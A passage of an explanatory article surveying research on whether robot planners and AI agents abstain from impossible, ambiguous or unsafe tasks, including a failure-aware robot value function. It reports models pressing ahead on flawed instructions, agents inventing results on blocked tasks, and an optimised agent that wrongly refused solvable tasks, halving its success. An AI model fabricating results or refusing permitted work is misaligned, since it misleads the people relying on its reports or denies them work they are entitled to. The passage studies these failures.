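Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, tested models that plan for robots. They paired 1,250 images with 6,069 instructions that a robot should decline or question, such as a request for a rubber duck that isn't there. The best model abstained on 39.0% of them, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, a model made for robots, abstained on 16.5%. The models did worst when several objects matched the description, abstaining only 2.6% of the time. They usually picked one and went ahead.

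Adding a policy on abstaining and a few examples to the prompt raised the robotics model's abstention rate from 18.2% to 93.6% on a subset of 1,000 instructions. The model may have become better at telling good requests from bad ones, or it may only have started refusing more often regardless of the request. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, because every instruction in it calls for abstention and a model that refused everything would score 100%.

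The evidence on whether longer reasoning helps is mixed. It made GPT-5.4 abstain less often in the robot test. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, it reduced the share of tasks wrongly continued by 14.6 percentage points for two Qwen models but increased it by 4.7 points for the largest.

*Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors by pairing solvable tasks with blocked versions. In one blocked task, the agent has to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. On command-line tasks, the agent recognised the obstacle in 54 of 64 cases (84.4%) but responded properly in only 26 (40.6%). To respond properly, it had to invent no result, give up by its own action and name the right reason. Better detection alone would not have fixed most of the failures.

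Chen and colleagues then used an automated search to improve the prompts and control code around the model. When the search rewarded only correct refusals, the correct-refusal rate on customer-service tasks rose from 42.2% to 60.9% on the tasks used for the search. It stayed at 25.0% on 32 new blocked tasks, and the share of 32 new solvable tasks that the model solved fell from 59.4% to 28.1%. When the search rewarded both correct refusals and solved tasks, the model solved 59.4% of the new solvable tasks, wrongly refused none, and correctly refused 31.3% of the new blocked tasks. Each result comes from one run, so the gain of two correct refusals could be chance.

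The search gave equal credit for a correct refusal and a solved task, on sets where half or more of the tasks were blocked. If 5% of tasks were impossible, as in the first example, unnecessary refusals would do far more harm in total, and the same settings might be worse than never refusing.

### Damage on the way

A goal can be reachable but not worth attempting. For an agent in A, a perfect reachability test would accept D without indicating that the one-way drop prevents the agent from returning.

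Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations*, use a value that takes failure into account. Their robot system, VINE, estimates the probability that the robot reaches a goal state before it enters a failure state:

$$V = \Pr(\tau_{\text{goal}} < \tau_{\text{failure}})$$

Each $\tau$ is a hitting time. Suppose two routes always get the agent to F, but the shorter one breaks a vase one time in five and the longer one never does. If a broken vase counts as failure, the shorter route has a value of 0.8 and the longer one a value of 1.

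VINE learns this value from recordings of a person controlling the robot, including the failed attempts that other projects usually discard. Before the robot moves, a planner generates several sequences of intermediate steps and picks the highest-scoring one. It picks one even when every score is low, so refusing a goal would require a score threshold here as well.

The value accounts only for harm that someone labelled. In VINE's data, an attempt counts as a failure if the robot violated the instruction or ended in a state it couldn't recover from. An attempt in which the robot reached its goal but scratched the table on the way would count as a success.
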